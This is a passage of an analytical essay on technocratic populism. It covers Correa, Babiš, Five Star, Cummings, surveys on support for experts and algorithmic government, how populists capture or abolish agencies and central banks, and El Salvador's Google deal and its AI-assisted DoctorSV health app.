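This did Correa little harm with voters, who gave him 57 per cent in his third presidential election in 2013. Social spending had almost doubled as a share of the economy between 2006 and 2011, and the poverty rate had fallen from 37 to 29 per cent. Correa could present these figures as proof of competence, but it is hard to say how much the planners contributed. Poverty had fallen faster before he took office, from 49 to 37 per cent in three years, and an oil boom paid for much of the new spending.

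Correa's chosen successor, Lenín Moreno, broke with him after the 2017 election. As de la Torre recounts in *Latin America's Shifting Politics*, Moreno took over Correa's party and pushed for a constitutional bar on Correa's permanent re-election. Correa had filled the courts and oversight bodies with loyalists, but they gave him little protection once someone else was president.

### The Czech state as a firm

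Guasti and Buštíková (2020) brought together eleven articles on such leaders in *Varieties of Technocratic Populism around the World*. They stress technocratic populism's emphasis on output, with leaders promising results to ordinary people who are tired of bad government. The collection covers quite different leaders, including Silvio Berlusconi, who offered Italians his record as a businessman, and the billionaire Bidzina Ivanishvili, who has ruled Georgia through proxies since 2012. The chapter on Ivanishvili describes the technocratic appeal as a façade for rule by an oligarch. Rodrigo Barrenechea and Eduardo Dargent found that populists and technocrats in Latin America coexist more often than they fight. Whether they fight depends on the programme the populist was elected on and the state of the economy when he came to power.

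These scholars have studied Andrej Babiš most closely. He built the agricultural and chemical group Agrofert, founded a party called ANO and in 2013 bought the country's leading newspaper group. ANO joined the government as a junior partner that winter and led it after winning the 2017 election. Members who disagreed with Babiš had very little to bargain with, because the party had about 3,300 members, owed him a great deal of money and, after a 2017 rule change, let him rearrange its candidate lists.

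In practice, running the state as a firm meant that Babiš dealt with problems himself. "Call me and I will fix it right away," he told people on social media. *Best in Covid* (Buštíková and Baboš, 2020) describes the case of Max, a toddler with a rare muscle disease whose parents had raised more than two million euros online for treatment abroad. The finance ministry caused an outcry when it said the family would owe tax on the money. Babiš promised to help and spoke to the public health insurers, and the two largest agreed to pay for Max and two other boys. The rules for everybody else stayed the same, so another patient with a similar illness would have needed his own campaign and the luck to get the prime minister's attention.

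Babiš had far less power than Correa, because he never had a majority of his own. Before he became prime minister, the other parties passed a law against his conflicts of interest without a single vote from ANO, and the Constitutional Court upheld it. ANO's justice ministers twice tried and failed to change the judicial system. Guasti, who measured Czech accountability from 2013 to 2019 with indices from the V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg, concluded that the courts, free media and civil society were the most effective checks on him. She attributes the weakening of elections and parliamentary oversight mostly to polarisation and a fragmented party system, and holds Babiš responsible mainly for the damage to the media.

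### The pandemic as a test

Covid-19 made it easier to see whether Babiš followed experts or used them. An elected minister had always led the Czech Republic's Central Emergency Task Force for epidemics. In March 2020 the job should have gone to Jan Hamáček, the interior minister, but he belonged to the Social Democrats, ANO's coalition partner, and Babiš saw him as a rival. Babiš instead chose Roman Prymula, an epidemiologist and deputy health minister who lacked the security clearance that deputy ministers are supposed to have. After two chaotic weeks in which ministries competed to buy masks, Hamáček took over.

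The government did follow medical advice that spring. It closed the borders and made everyone wear masks, and by early September a country of 10.6 million people had recorded 426 deaths. Prymula became a star, and in an April survey 34 per cent of adults named him as the person doing most against the virus, ahead of both Hamáček and Babiš.

But outsiders found it hard to check his reasoning. According to Buštíková and Baboš, the health ministry's statistics institute kept its data from academics and even from other ministries. Daniel Münich, an economist who advised the task force, complained that Prymula had thrown him out of a meeting for asking for more data. The ministry cited privacy, which is a good reason to withhold patient records but hardly explains why the Senate was still asking in May for a detailed analysis of the epidemic.

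Over the summer the public wanted restrictions lifted, and the government lifted them. Babiš later admitted this was a mistake. Rastislav Maďar, an epidemiologist who advised the health minister, resigned in August after the government issued contradictory rules on masks in schools. The health minister resigned in September. Prymula replaced him and held the post for about a month. By the time he left, the Czech Republic was recording more new cases per person than any other country.

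Buštíková and Baboš read these departures as attempts to draw public anger away from the prime minister. They are probably right about the general pattern, but two of the cases are less clear. Babiš dismissed Prymula after a newspaper photographed him leaving a restaurant that should have been closed under his own rules, and a health minister in any country might have lost the job for that. The chief public health officer who lost her job in March had wrongly played down the threat of the virus.

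Slovakia allows a cleaner comparison between popular and unpopular advice. How much its prime minister, Igor Matovič, deferred to experts seems to have depended a good deal on who was complaining. Within two days of taking office in March 2020, he set up his own emergency task force, which kept no minutes, alongside the legal one. When critics objected to a rule that confined shopping by pensioners, who seldom voted for his party, to a few hours in the morning, he said he would respect whatever the experts approved. But when police checks during a curfew, which experts had recommended, left drivers stuck for hours, he blamed the police for misunderstanding the government's intentions.

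Babiš at first put an epidemiologist in front of the cameras, but populists elsewhere often treated experts worse. In an interview with the Illiberalism Studies Program, *Petra Guasti on Technocratic Populism and the Covid-19 Global Pandemic*, Guasti says populist governments that had first played down the disease made scapegoats of experts, among others.

*The Populist Vs Anti-Populist Divide in the Time of Pandemic* (2022) describes how Babiš's opponents made the pandemic a theme of the 2021 election, after which he lost office. His very public failure in handling the pandemic did not discredit his claim to competence for long. He has since returned as prime minister, and the political scientist Vlastimil Havlík says in the European Center for Populism Studies' *Babiš's Government Is Not Good News for the Quality of Czech Democracy* that he still presents himself as a skilful manager, although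 ANO has given up its early claim to be neither left nor right.

### Online votes in Italy and data scientists in Downing Street

Five Star, the Italian movement that treated ordinary citizens as experts, began collecting their knowledge in 2016 through an online platform named after the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Members could comment on bills, choose parliamentary candidates and vote on questions from the leadership. The platform replaced much of what branches and congresses do in an ordinary party. A private association under Davide Casaleggio, the son of the movement's co-founder, ran the platform, so the person in charge of counting votes answered to neither the members nor the movement's elected politicians.

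Five Star's members approved nearly every important proposal. In 2018, some 94 per cent of those voting backed a coalition with the right-wing League. A year later, 79 per cent backed one with the Democratic Party, which Five Star had spent years attacking. In 2021, 59 per cent agreed to join a government under the former central banker Mario Draghi, after reading a question that emphasised the benefits of joining. Whoever wrote the question and chose the date seems to have had most of the power, though the members may instead have changed their minds each time the leaders did.

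Members sometimes voted against the founders' wishes. In 2014, on an earlier version of the system, they voted to repeal the criminal offence of illegal immigration, although Grillo and the elder Casaleggio had rebuked their own senators for proposing it. The founders accepted the result. Three years later, members in Genoa picked Marika Cassimatis, a teacher, to run for mayor, and Grillo cancelled her candidacy and asked the movement to trust him. In 2019, Italy's data protection authority fined the association because the platform didn't adequately protect the secrecy and integrity of votes. The movement had hoped to do without intermediaries, but it had come to depend on the association. When the two separated in 2021 after a quarrel over money, Five Star couldn't get hold of its own membership list for several weeks.

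Dominic Cummings wanted more conventional experts. He had directed the campaign to leave the European Union, and in January 2020, as Boris Johnson's chief adviser, he published a blog post inviting data scientists and "weirdos and misfits" to work in Downing Street. The data science team that followed, known as 10DS, served the prime minister's office directly. Other parts of government lost power to that office. Sajid Javid, for example, resigned as chancellor that February rather than dismiss his own advisers on Johnson's orders. In September the government's scientific committee recommended a short lockdown. Cummings later told MPs that he had asked a data scientist from the team to show Johnson where infections were heading, and that Johnson had still refused to order the lockdown. Cummings was hostile to Johnson by the time he testified, but the refusal is not in doubt, and England went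 into a longer lockdown in November. Cummings left that month, but the data team stayed, perhaps because its analysts could be useful to any prime minister.

### Voters who want both

Such leaders have a large potential audience. Bertsou and Caramani (2020), in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, tested Gove's remark about experts with a survey in nine European democracies. They measured three attitudes: elitism (the belief that a capable minority should guide everyone else), expertise (the belief that knowledge can identify the best policy), and anti-politics (the belief that parties and politicians harm the common good). They then used latent class analysis to group people by the pattern of their answers, which avoids having to choose a score above which somebody counts as a technocrat.

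About 12 per cent of citizens fell into the technocratic group, with larger shares in southern and eastern Europe. Compared with populists, they were better educated, trusted political institutions more and avoided the political extremes. As the theory predicts, populists shared the technocratic group's dislike of politics but rejected its elitism. To the researchers' surprise, populists also strongly preferred expertise, so people who resent being governed by an elite may still want a competent government.

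Later surveys found the same overlap. The University of St. Gallen's *Technocratic attitudes in Europe and the US* (2025) reports on Bertsou's December 2020 survey of more than 10,000 people in ten countries. It classes 15.2 per cent as technocratic, 18.1 per cent as populist and 14.5 per cent as party-democratic. *The ideological profile of the technocratic citizen* (Bertsou, Caramani and Koedam, 2024) uses responses from the same month from about 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States and Australia. It classes 16.3 per cent as technocratic, 14.1 per cent as populist and 15.3 per cent as party-democratic. Americans were more often populist (19.1 per cent) than technocratic (12.1 per cent), while only 5.4 per cent of the Dutch were populist.

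The boundaries of these groups depend partly on which countries the researchers analyse together, so the groups are less clear-cut than the exact percentages imply. Italy's technocratic share for the same month is 18.5 per cent in one analysis and 22.6 per cent in the other. In both analyses, more than half of all respondents belong to none of the three groups, meaning they have no consistent theory of who should govern.

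Support for experts is much higher when people are asked a simpler question. In 2015, according to an LSE (2016) article, 83 per cent of Poles and 84 per cent of Romanians approved of having experts make political decisions. In the 2020 survey, only 21.5 per cent of Poles and 17 per cent of Romanians were in the technocratic group. Both results can be right, because anyone who wants a more competent government is likely to answer yes to a general question about experts, whereas people in the technocratic group must also hold elitist views and dislike party politics.

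Spanish research shows that support for experts in politics depends heavily on what people think the experts would do. Fernández-Vázquez, Lavezzolo and Ramiro, in *The technocratic side of populist attitudes*, found that the largest group in their sample wanted both rule by the people and experts in politics. But Ernesto Ganuza and Joan Font, in work included in Guasti and Buštíková's collection, combined a survey with focus groups and found that most people wanted experts to advise and still supported representative democracy. *Why do people like technocrats* finds that the public still considers party politicians better negotiators. These findings are consistent if many Spaniards want better-informed politicians rather than government by specialists.

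The evidence conflicts more sharply on who votes for technocratic populists. The attitude surveys suggest that a leader could recruit these voters from among populists who distrust politicians but like expertise. Yet Maria Snegovaya, another contributor to the collection, compared French and Czech voters and found that supporters of technocratic populists had little in common except higher trust in political institutions. That trust may be a result of winning, since people tend to trust institutions more when their own side runs them, and Macron and Babiš were both in power for part of the time scholars were studying them. The finding could also mean that the attitudes people report in questionnaires are a poor guide to how they vote.

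The surveys do explain why a politician might want a scientist beside him. The University of St. Gallen summary describes a "technocratic effect", in which people accept a policy more readily when it comes from experts than when it comes from party leaders, particularly if they would otherwise oppose it. Governments that ignore experts can also lose approval. Technocratic citizens rated their governments lower in Britain and the United States, where policy departed from scientific advice during the pandemic. But these citizens are a different group from the populists, and according to the summary, groups that all want expertise may disagree about whose. A populist voter's wish for expertise is therefore weak evidence that he would defend an independent scientist against a leader he trusts, since he might prefer the leader's scientist.

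### Letting an AI decide

An AI system could appeal to people who dislike politicians and want competence, since it has no party and no seat to defend. The evidence that they would accept one is thin and somewhat contradictory. In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about replacing some national legislators with an algorithm, and 51 per cent of the Europeans were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, but 69 per cent of the British were against.

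For *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge decisions that EU politicians made alone, as they do now, that an AI system made alone, or that the two made together. Participants tended to regard the AI deciding alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and results of joint decisions about as highly as those of the existing arrangement, but thought the existing arrangement gave citizens more of a say.

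The difference probably comes partly from the questions. Respondents may agree to give a legislator's seat to an algorithm because they dislike legislators, without picturing the algorithm at work. In the experiment, people had to judge particular ways of making decisions. The majority in the first survey also doesn't show whether the people who most distrust politicians are the ones who would trust a machine, which a technopopulist would need to know. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so neither is a good guide to opinion in 2026. If the experiment is right, though, a leader who used an AI to help him decide would win support more easily than one who proposed to hand over the decision, and he would also keep his power.

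### What the leaders wanted from experts

Correa, Babiš and Johnson wanted experts for the results they might produce and for the impression of competence they gave. The experts kept their influence while their advice suited the leader, but lost some of it when they threatened mining revenue or a summer without restrictions. In Five Star, Grillo could overrule the members too. Prymula's career suggests that even experts who agree with the leader may lose influence, because an expert publicly identified with a policy is easy to blame for it.

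But nearly all these experts owed their positions to the leader, so their treatment is weak evidence of how he would deal with a body he couldn't dismiss. Babiš couldn't dismiss Czech judges. In April 2020 a Prague court ruled that several of his government's emergency measures, including the closure of large shops, were illegal, and gave the government a week to correct them. Babiš and the Czech president first accused the court of endangering public health, but Guasti reports that the government then accepted the ruling in full.

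## What populist governments do to agencies: takeover, neglect or abolition

Babiš had to accept the Czech judges. Populists with more votes in parliament, or weaker opponents, have been able to choose how to deal with the regulators, judges and central bankers who obstruct them.

### Two questions and four strategies

Bauer and Becker (2020), in *Democratic backsliding, populism, and public administration*, describe four ways populists in office treat the state's administration: they capture, reform, dismantle or sabotage it. Talbot (2020), in *Populists in power*, explains that these categories rest on whether the leader sees the state as useful or wants less of it, and whether the country's public administration is robust or fragile. Its robustness depends mostly on how long it has worked under democratic government and how well established it is.

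| | Fragile administration | Robust administration |
|---|---|---|
| Leader sees the state as useful | Capture (Viktor Orbán, Hungary) | Reform (Christoph Blocher, Switzerland) |
| Leader wants less of the state | Dismantling (Alberto Fujimori, Peru) | Sabotage (Donald Trump's first term) |

Orbán wanted a strong state and inherited an administration with little democratic tradition. His government gave civil service posts to loyalists, merged ministries and moved local powers to county offices under central control. The administration Fujimori inherited was also weak, but he considered the state inefficient and corrupt, so he cut it back and sidelined its regulators. He also set up a Ministry of the Presidency to run the main infrastructure projects, which gave him power over much of what was left of the state.

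American agencies are hard to dismantle because they are old and firmly established in law. In his first term, Trump instead appointed people who opposed their agencies' missions, or left posts empty. Scott Pruitt, his first head of the Environmental Protection Agency, worked to undo the agency's climate rules from the Obama years. This is close to hollowing out, since the agency kept its legal powers while its leaders tried not to use them. Blocher, Switzerland's justice minister from 2004 to 2007, had the least freedom to act of the four. He shared the government with six colleagues, most of them from other parties, and parliament removed him after one term.

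Bauer and Becker also list five things populists target: structures, resources, personnel, norms and accountability. A government might move a regulator into a ministry, cut its budget, replace its staff, reward loyalty over impartiality, or stop it from reporting to parliament. It can do several of these at once without closing the regulator.

Each of the four leaders illustrates one box of the table, so the scheme shows what populists can do but not how often they do it. Bauer has since dropped reform from the scheme, because all governments reform something, not just populist ones. He has added bypassing, in which a leader leaves the existing administration alone and builds another beside it. In Mexico, for example, Andrés Manuel López Obrador's government hired more than 19,000 former party members and sympathisers as "Servants of the Nation" to deal with the public directly. Talbot had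 already noticed something similar in Britain, where Boris Johnson's government ran its £22 billion Covid testing programme through an organisation whose head was neither a minister nor a civil servant.

Bauer now describes Trump's second term as a mixture of dismantling and capture. The main change since 2017 was that Trump and his advisers knew how to use the machinery of government. He was no fonder of the state in January 2025, and American administration was not obviously much more fragile. The boxes are therefore better read as options open to a leader than as types of leader.

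The question about the leader's view of the state also seems too broad, because the same leader may want to shrink one agency and expand another. In *Populist Actors Boost State Capacity for Some, While Undermining It Overall*, an interview by Gultasli, the Oxford researcher Edward Knudsen says that populists strengthen the state for the groups they favour while weakening it overall, and that control of taxing and spending is their main target. Fujimori, the standard example of a populist who dismantles agencies, rebuilt Peru's tax agency into one of the most capable bodies in the country. Trump ordered the hiring of 10,000 more immigration officers in his first week as president. Whether a leader has a use for an agency's powers probably predicts what will happen to it better than whether he likes government.

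### Pressure on central banks

Central banks allow the best statistical test of how populists treat independent experts, since nearly every country has one and economists have measured their independence for decades. *Populism and Central Bank Independence* (De Haan, 2025) cites data from the economist Carola Binder, in which about 10 per cent of central banks faced political pressure in an average year after 2010, and 39 per cent faced it at some point. According to *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024), pressure was about twice as common in countries whose leaders gave at least somewhat populist speeches. That comparison covers only 32 central banks, 19 of them under such leaders, so different results in a few countries would change it noticeably.

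In *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, Gavin and Manger (2023) asked whether government pressure on central banks works. They model the pressure as a bargaining game between a government, a central bank and the financial markets. A public quarrel may frighten investors, so a government that starts one when it could have made its threats in private shows that it is serious. The model predicts that a populist willing to take that risk will often get lower interest rates without changing the bank's legal status. To test this, Gavin and Manger used machine learning to find signs of public pressure in more than 9,000 Economist Intelligence Unit country reports.

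Populists were more likely than other politicians to attack the central bank in public, and more likely to get what they wanted. Interest rates fell and inflation rose after public pressure from populist governments, but not after pressure from other governments. Central Banking's *Populists can pressure central banks to cut rates, paper finds* puts the effect at 30 basis points, or 0.3 of a percentage point, for the most populist governments, but many central banks move rates by nearly that much at a single meeting. Pressure from financial markets could also persuade a government to leave the bank alone. Few regulators outside central banking have thousands of investors watching for interference, so other regulators could well fare worse.

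Economists disagree about whether populists also weaken the laws that protect central banks. Gavin and Manger describe changes to the statutes as uncommon. Thies's *Populism and Central Bank Independence* (2022) concluded that contemporary populism does not directly threaten independence, although left-wing populism may reduce it in law. But Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan's *Populism and central bank independence*, which used annual data from about 60 countries between 1996 and 2018, found that legal independence tended to fall as populist rhetoric increased within a country. The fall was about 4.6 percentage points on one index and 11.7 on another, which suggests that the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. But countries that were more populist on average did not have less independent central banks.

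Meanwhile, central banks in general were gaining independence. *Central bank independence* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026) cites one count in which reforms after 2016 strengthened independence in 35 cases and weakened it in 7. Ana Carolina Garriga, however, finds many more reductions over the past two decades. Populism may have pushed against this strong trend, which would help explain why studies with different measures disagree.

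Scheurer and colleagues found that populists were no more likely than other leaders to replace a central bank governor before the legal term ended. They suggest that dismissing a governor is visible and damaging to the government, and that pressuring the governor may make it unnecessary. But their data end in 2018, just before Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three Turkish governors in less than two years. De Haan treats Türkiye as a clear exception.

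A patient leader can also wait for the governor's term to end and then appoint a friend, which a study of early dismissals would miss. Orbán did this in 2013, when he appointed his economy minister, György Matolcsy, to run the Hungarian central bank. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) used biographies, press coverage and expert opinion to judge the motives behind governors' appointments. It found that appointments had become more political since the 1980s, particularly after reforms meant to protect central banks from politicians. A politician who can no longer give a governor orders has more reason to care who the governor is. Politically motivated appointments also went with less independence in practice, so a reform could increase a bank's legal independence while encouraging the government to capture it through the appointment.

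### Hungary's media authority

Long terms are meant to stop any single government from appointing all of an agency's members, but they entrench one party's appointees if it fills every seat at once. In 2010, Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, created a Media Council of five members with nine-year terms, elected by a two-thirds majority of parliament. Fidesz held two-thirds of the seats in parliament, and all five members were its nominees. In 2021, Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, lost its frequency after the council refused to renew its licence.

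The council's president resigned in 2021, a year before her term was due to end and a few months before the 2022 election. Parliament gave her successor, András Koltay, a nine-year term that would have run until 2030. If the opposition had won the election, it would have had to govern with Orbán's choice of regulator for its whole term. Fidesz won, so the arrangement was not tested until the party lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party in 2026.

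Under the new government, parliament amended the media law on 23 June. ta3's *Radikálna reforma v Maďarsku prešla* (2026) reports that the terms of the public media's leaders ended four days later, the day after the law appeared in the official gazette. On 22 September, according to infoGyőr (2026), parliament elected the media lawyer Gábor Polyák president of the Media Council for five years, and four members for four years. ma.hu's *Pont került a végére, ki vezeti a médiahatóságot a következő években* (2026) records that Polyák also became head of the wider media and communications authority on 12 October. Long terms therefore gave Fidesz's appointees very little protection against a majority that could change the law.

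It is harder to say whether the new media bodies will be independent. Serdült (2026), in *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia*, liked much of the draft law, including governing boards with balanced membership and open competition for senior jobs. But she also found rules that a government could abuse to undermine editors. In September, parliament chose three council members whom Tisza had nominated and one from Mi Hazánk, a far-right opposition party. It voted down the candidates of Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally, and both of those parties walked out. The speaker said parliament would vote again on rejected candidates who had the support of a third of its members, so these may be early problems in a fairer system. A better test of the council's independence will come when it has to decide a case against Magyar's friends.

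Replacing the people at the top is also easier than replacing the officials below them. Before Orbán lost, Bauer warned in *Populist governments as a threat from within the state* that a liberal successor would inherit generations of officials whom Fidesz had selected or trained, and that Jair Bolsonaro's military appointees were still in their posts in Brazil after he left office. The new Hungarian government is only a few months old, so it is too early to tell whether he was right about the lower-ranking officials.

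### Poland's courts

Law and Justice never had Orbán's two-thirds majority, but it used appointments in much the same way. In December 2015, soon after winning power, it elected five judges to nine-year terms on Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, including three for seats that the previous parliament had already filled. The party then changed the law so that parliament, rather than judges, chose most members of the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates new judges. By the time Law and Justice left office in 2023, the council had nominated more than 2,000 judges.

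Donald Tusk's coalition promised to undo this but could do much less than Magyar later did in Hungary. The president, Andrzej Duda, was an ally of Law and Justice, and the coalition lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override his veto. When it passed bills to change the council and the tribunal in 2024, Duda sent them to the tribunal for review. Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, won the presidency in 2025, and until his term ends in 2030 he can refuse to sign new laws.

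Tusk's government therefore did what it could without legislation, and some of that was legally doubtful. It stopped publishing the tribunal's rulings in the official journal, on the grounds that the court was improperly constituted, and replaced the management of public television within days of taking office. Bauer had noted that populists can drive defenders of liberal democracy to use illiberal methods themselves. The government's defenders reply that obeying an unlawfully composed court would have been no more lawful. But the judges nominated by the reshaped council have decided many ordinary cases, and people who won property or got divorced in those cases have good reason to want the judgments to stand.

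Poland and Hungary both used nine-year terms, but Law and Justice's appointees have lasted better than Fidesz's because Hungary's next government could rewrite the statute and Poland's could not. A captured body may therefore be easiest to recover where the new government has nearly unlimited power, but the next populist could also retake it most easily there.

### Mexico's closures

Mexico is the strongest evidence that populists abolish expert bodies. López Obrador, president from 2018 to 2024, complained of a "golden bureaucracy". Dussauge-Laguna's *How populists damage governments* describes how López Obrador extended political control over regulators, attacked the reputations of independent agencies and closed some institutions for ideological reasons. In February 2024 he proposed a constitutional reform to close seven more bodies. The reform took effect that December under his successor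 and ally, Claudia Sheinbaum, and the closures followed over the next year.

| Body that closed | Its work | Where its powers went |
|---|---|---|
| INAI | Access to information and data protection | Mostly to the anti-corruption ministry |
| COFECE | Competition | A new antitrust commission attached to the economy ministry |
| IFT | Telecommunications | A new commission within the digital agency; competition cases to the antitrust commission |
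| CRE | Regulation of electricity and fuel markets | A new commission under the energy ministry |
| CNH | Oil and gas exploration | Mostly to the energy ministry |
| Coneval | Measuring poverty and evaluating social programmes | The national statistics institute |
| Mejoredu | Evaluating education | The education ministry |

Some of the bodies were more independent than others from the start. For example, the constitution gave the information institute, the competition commission and the telecommunications institute autonomy from the government, while the two energy regulators were already less independent of it.

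Several of these agencies had been taken over or neglected before the government abolished them. In 2019 the Senate twice rejected López Obrador's candidates for the energy regulator, and he appointed four commissioners anyway, as the law then allowed. In 2023 the information institute could not hold valid meetings for months because the Senate had left three of its seven seats empty. This lasted until the Supreme Court let the remaining four commissioners decide cases. The government later abolished both bodies, which a survey of their condition in 2022 or 2023 would have missed.

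All seven closures count as abolition, but Mexico still regulates electricity and investigates monopolies, and ministers now have more influence over both. A citizen whose request for a federal document is refused can no longer appeal to an autonomous institute, only to an authority inside the same government. This gives the ruler much of what he would have gained by capturing the institute, and he doesn't have to wait for its commissioners to leave.

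The seven cases may not all be disguised capture, though. Poverty statistics went to an institute that has its own constitutional autonomy. The new competition and telecommunications commissions have boards and some technical independence in law, perhaps partly because Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada contains commitments on both subjects. Whether these successors are captured depends on how they decide cases and whether they ever rule against the government's wishes. The government's argument that the old bodies were expensive and duplicated work also has some merit for some of them. It is weakest for the information institute, whose purpose was to check the government.

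Mexico is therefore evidence against the idea that populists keep useful institutions intact, though it is consistent with their keeping useful powers. The government had enough votes to amend the constitution, so it could keep the powers without keeping the institutions.

### How often American agencies end

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62 per cent of 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended. Political scientists had long believed that such agencies almost never end. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman had found that 148 of 175 organisations in the federal government in 1923, or about 85 per cent, still existed in 1973.

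Much of the difference comes from which agencies they counted. Kaufman's organisations had already survived until 1923, and many were old and well established. He looked only at 1923 and 1973, so he also missed any agency created and closed between those years. Lewis tracked agencies from their creation, so he counted those that closed early. His broader list also included agencies that presidents had created on their own authority, which a successor can close without asking Congress.

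Lewis found that politics helps predict when agencies are closed, contrary to the idea that bureaucracies are immortal. Agencies were in greatest danger when opponents of the politicians who created them came to power. In later work, he found that agencies more insulated from the president lasted longer. This could be because insulation makes agencies harder to close, or because Congress insulates the agencies it cares most about and would defend anyway.

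None of this research separates populists from other politicians, and two recent events make the old figures less reliable. The Trump administration closed USAID, the foreign aid agency, in 2025, although it dated from 1961. *Trump v. Slaughter* gave presidents wider power to dismiss agency heads, so insulation may protect agencies less than it did in Lewis's data. Easier dismissal could also save some agencies, since a president who can replace an agency's leaders has less reason to abolish it.

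### What the counts leave out

As with Kaufman's missing agencies, a study comparing capture with abolition can undercount abolition if it looks only at agencies that survive. Suppose a populist takes office in a country with ten expert bodies, closes three, captures four and leaves three alone. A researcher who studies the seven survivors six years later will find four captured and none abolished, and may conclude that populists prefer capture. The more agencies the populist closed, the more she will have missed. Closures are easy to overlook because a closed regulator stops producing the decisions, appointments and lawsuits that scholars can study in a captured one.

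This problem is especially strong in studies of central banks. A country with its own currency needs somebody to issue it, so a populist who hates central bankers will usually have to fight or replace them. The studies are therefore good evidence of how governments treat a body they can't easily do without, but they provide little evidence of how governments would treat an office whose closure most voters would not notice for years.

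Agencies that are never created are even harder to count. If a populist blocks a bill for a new safety agency, the records show no abolition, but the public has as little oversight as if an agency had been abolished. Lewis could track agencies from their creation but not from the first proposal. A government that dislikes expert regulation may oppose it mostly at the proposal stage, when there are no staff to dismiss and no licence holders to upset.

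Studies can also miss capture. It is harder to identify than a closure, which usually has a date and a law, because it can happen through a few appointments and phone calls, and researchers have to judge from an agency's decisions whether something improper took place. Gavin and Manger could detect only pressure that reached analysts' reports, so private pressure on the governor would not appear in their data. Scholars also look for capture in countries where they expect to find it, such as Hungary, and may overlook a small captured regulator in a country with a better reputation.

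Even the legal record can mislead about whether an agency still exists. In 1995 the US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science and technology, but it never repealed the law that created the office. The office still exists in law without a budget, so one could classify its fate as either abolition or an extreme case of hollowing out.

A fairer count would list every expert body, and every serious proposal for one, on the day a populist takes office. It would then track each organisation and its powers for at least a decade. Mexico would count as seven abolitions, with most of the powers moving closer to the president. Hungary's Media Council would need two entries, because Fidesz created the body and then took control of it. Without such a list, the number of famous captured agencies is a poor guide to how likely a populist is to prefer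 capturing an agency to closing it.

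## El Salvador: AI through presidential agreements, 2019–2026

Nayib Bukele began buying AI for the Salvadoran state after his party had replaced the judges who could have stopped him. He became president in June 2019 after campaigning against the two parties that had held the office for thirty years. In 2021 his party, Nuevas Ideas, won two-thirds of the seats in the Legislative Assembly. On 1 May, its first day, the new Assembly dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. The new judges soon ruled that Bukele could stand for a second consecutive term, although most lawyers had thought the constitution forbade it. He won that term in 2024 with about 85 per cent of the vote. The Assembly has since abolished term limits, and Nuevas Ideas has nominated him for a third term in the 2027 election.

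Bukele can agree a project with a technology company, announce it on television and have the Assembly pass any law the project needs, whereas Babiš had to bargain with coalition partners and obey Czech courts.

### Bitcoin and the Google agreement

Bukele's first big technology project was bitcoin, which El Salvador made legal tender in September 2021, before any other country. The government promised easier payments for the poor, easier transfers from Salvadorans abroad and more foreign investment. But very few people ever used it to pay for anything, according to Knobloch's *DoctorSV*. The human rights organisation Cristosal put the government's spending on the scheme at 329 million dollars, according to El Salvador Now's *Bukele Hands Over Medical Management in El Salvador to Google's AI* (2026), a translated report from El País.

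In early 2025 the Assembly made accepting bitcoin voluntary, under pressure from the International Monetary Fund, from which the government wanted a loan. By then no Salvadoran institution could still demand such a change. The country still holds large reserves of bitcoin, and the director of its Bitcoin Office, Stacy Herbert, now also promotes AI. In April 2026 she was selling tickets to a "SovAI Summit" at the National Palace and calling El Salvador the world's leading testbed for AI.

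El Salvador's seven-year agreement with Google dates from the summer of 2023. Its stated aim is to help the country become Central America's technology hub. Shortly after the announcement, Nuevas Ideas passed a measure obliging the state to set aside at least 500 million dollars for it, or about 78 dollars for each of the country's 6.4 million people. The government has kept the details confidential, so Salvadorans can't check what Google must provide in return. The agreement runs until about 2030, so if Bukele lost the 2027 election, his successor would inherit it.

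Google opened an office in the country in 2024. That June, Bukele chose Brian Roemmele as an adviser on AI in education and business, according to El Salvador Now's *Bukele Appoints Artificial Intelligence Expert as One of His Advisors* (2024).

### How DoctorSV treats a patient

The most ambitious product of the Google agreement is DoctorSV, a free app for consulting a doctor remotely. The government launched it in November 2025 with support from Google and the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. On 14 April 2026 Bukele went on national radio and television to announce a second phase, in which Google's Gemini model would help manage chronic illnesses such as diabetes and high blood pressure. He sat among a Google Cloud director, a physician, an epidemiologist and a manager from the development bank, and told viewers they were creating the best health system in the world.

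In a routine case, a patient with a new complaint, such as a persistent cough, downloads the app, creates a medical record and enters the symptoms in a form. The AI analyses the answers and books a video call with a doctor, who makes the diagnosis. The AI then recommends tests and monitors the treatment.

For chronic illness, the AI assistant does more before a doctor is involved. *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (Global Voices, 2026) reports how Edgardo Von Euw, the physician on the broadcast, outlined the process. The patient fills in a questionnaire, and the assistant checks the medical record for risk factors and orders laboratory tests without an in-person appointment. When the results arrive, it sends the doctor a "diagnostic classification", and the doctor cares for the patient through the app. The assistant then sends messages and schedules calls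 to keep the patient on the treatment. Bukele compared it to having a person dedicated to each Salvadoran, which he said even private medicine couldn't offer.

The doctor still makes the final decision, but only after the AI has classified the case. A careful doctor may treat the classification as a suggestion, while one with a long queue may simply accept it. Outsiders can't tell which is more common, because the government hasn't disclosed who the app's doctors are.

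It is also unclear who controls the records. DoctorSV creates a single medical record for each patient, and El Salvador Now describes the app as an experiment under Google's control that gives the company access to Salvadorans' health data. Because the agreement is confidential, patients cannot check where Google stores the data, how long it may keep them or whether it may use them to improve its models. Global Voices reports that cybersecurity experts have warned there is too little information to guarantee the records' safety. Salvadorans have some reason to worry, since hackers broke into several government institutions in 2024, and in 2021 journalists and activists found that the government's bitcoin wallet was using their personal data without permission.

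A patient who suspected a leak would have to turn to the state cybersecurity agency, which also enforces data protection. The president appoints its head for a renewable three-year term, according to Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador New Laws Threaten Free Expression Privacy* (2024). Bukele, who launched the app, therefore appoints the official who would investigate it.

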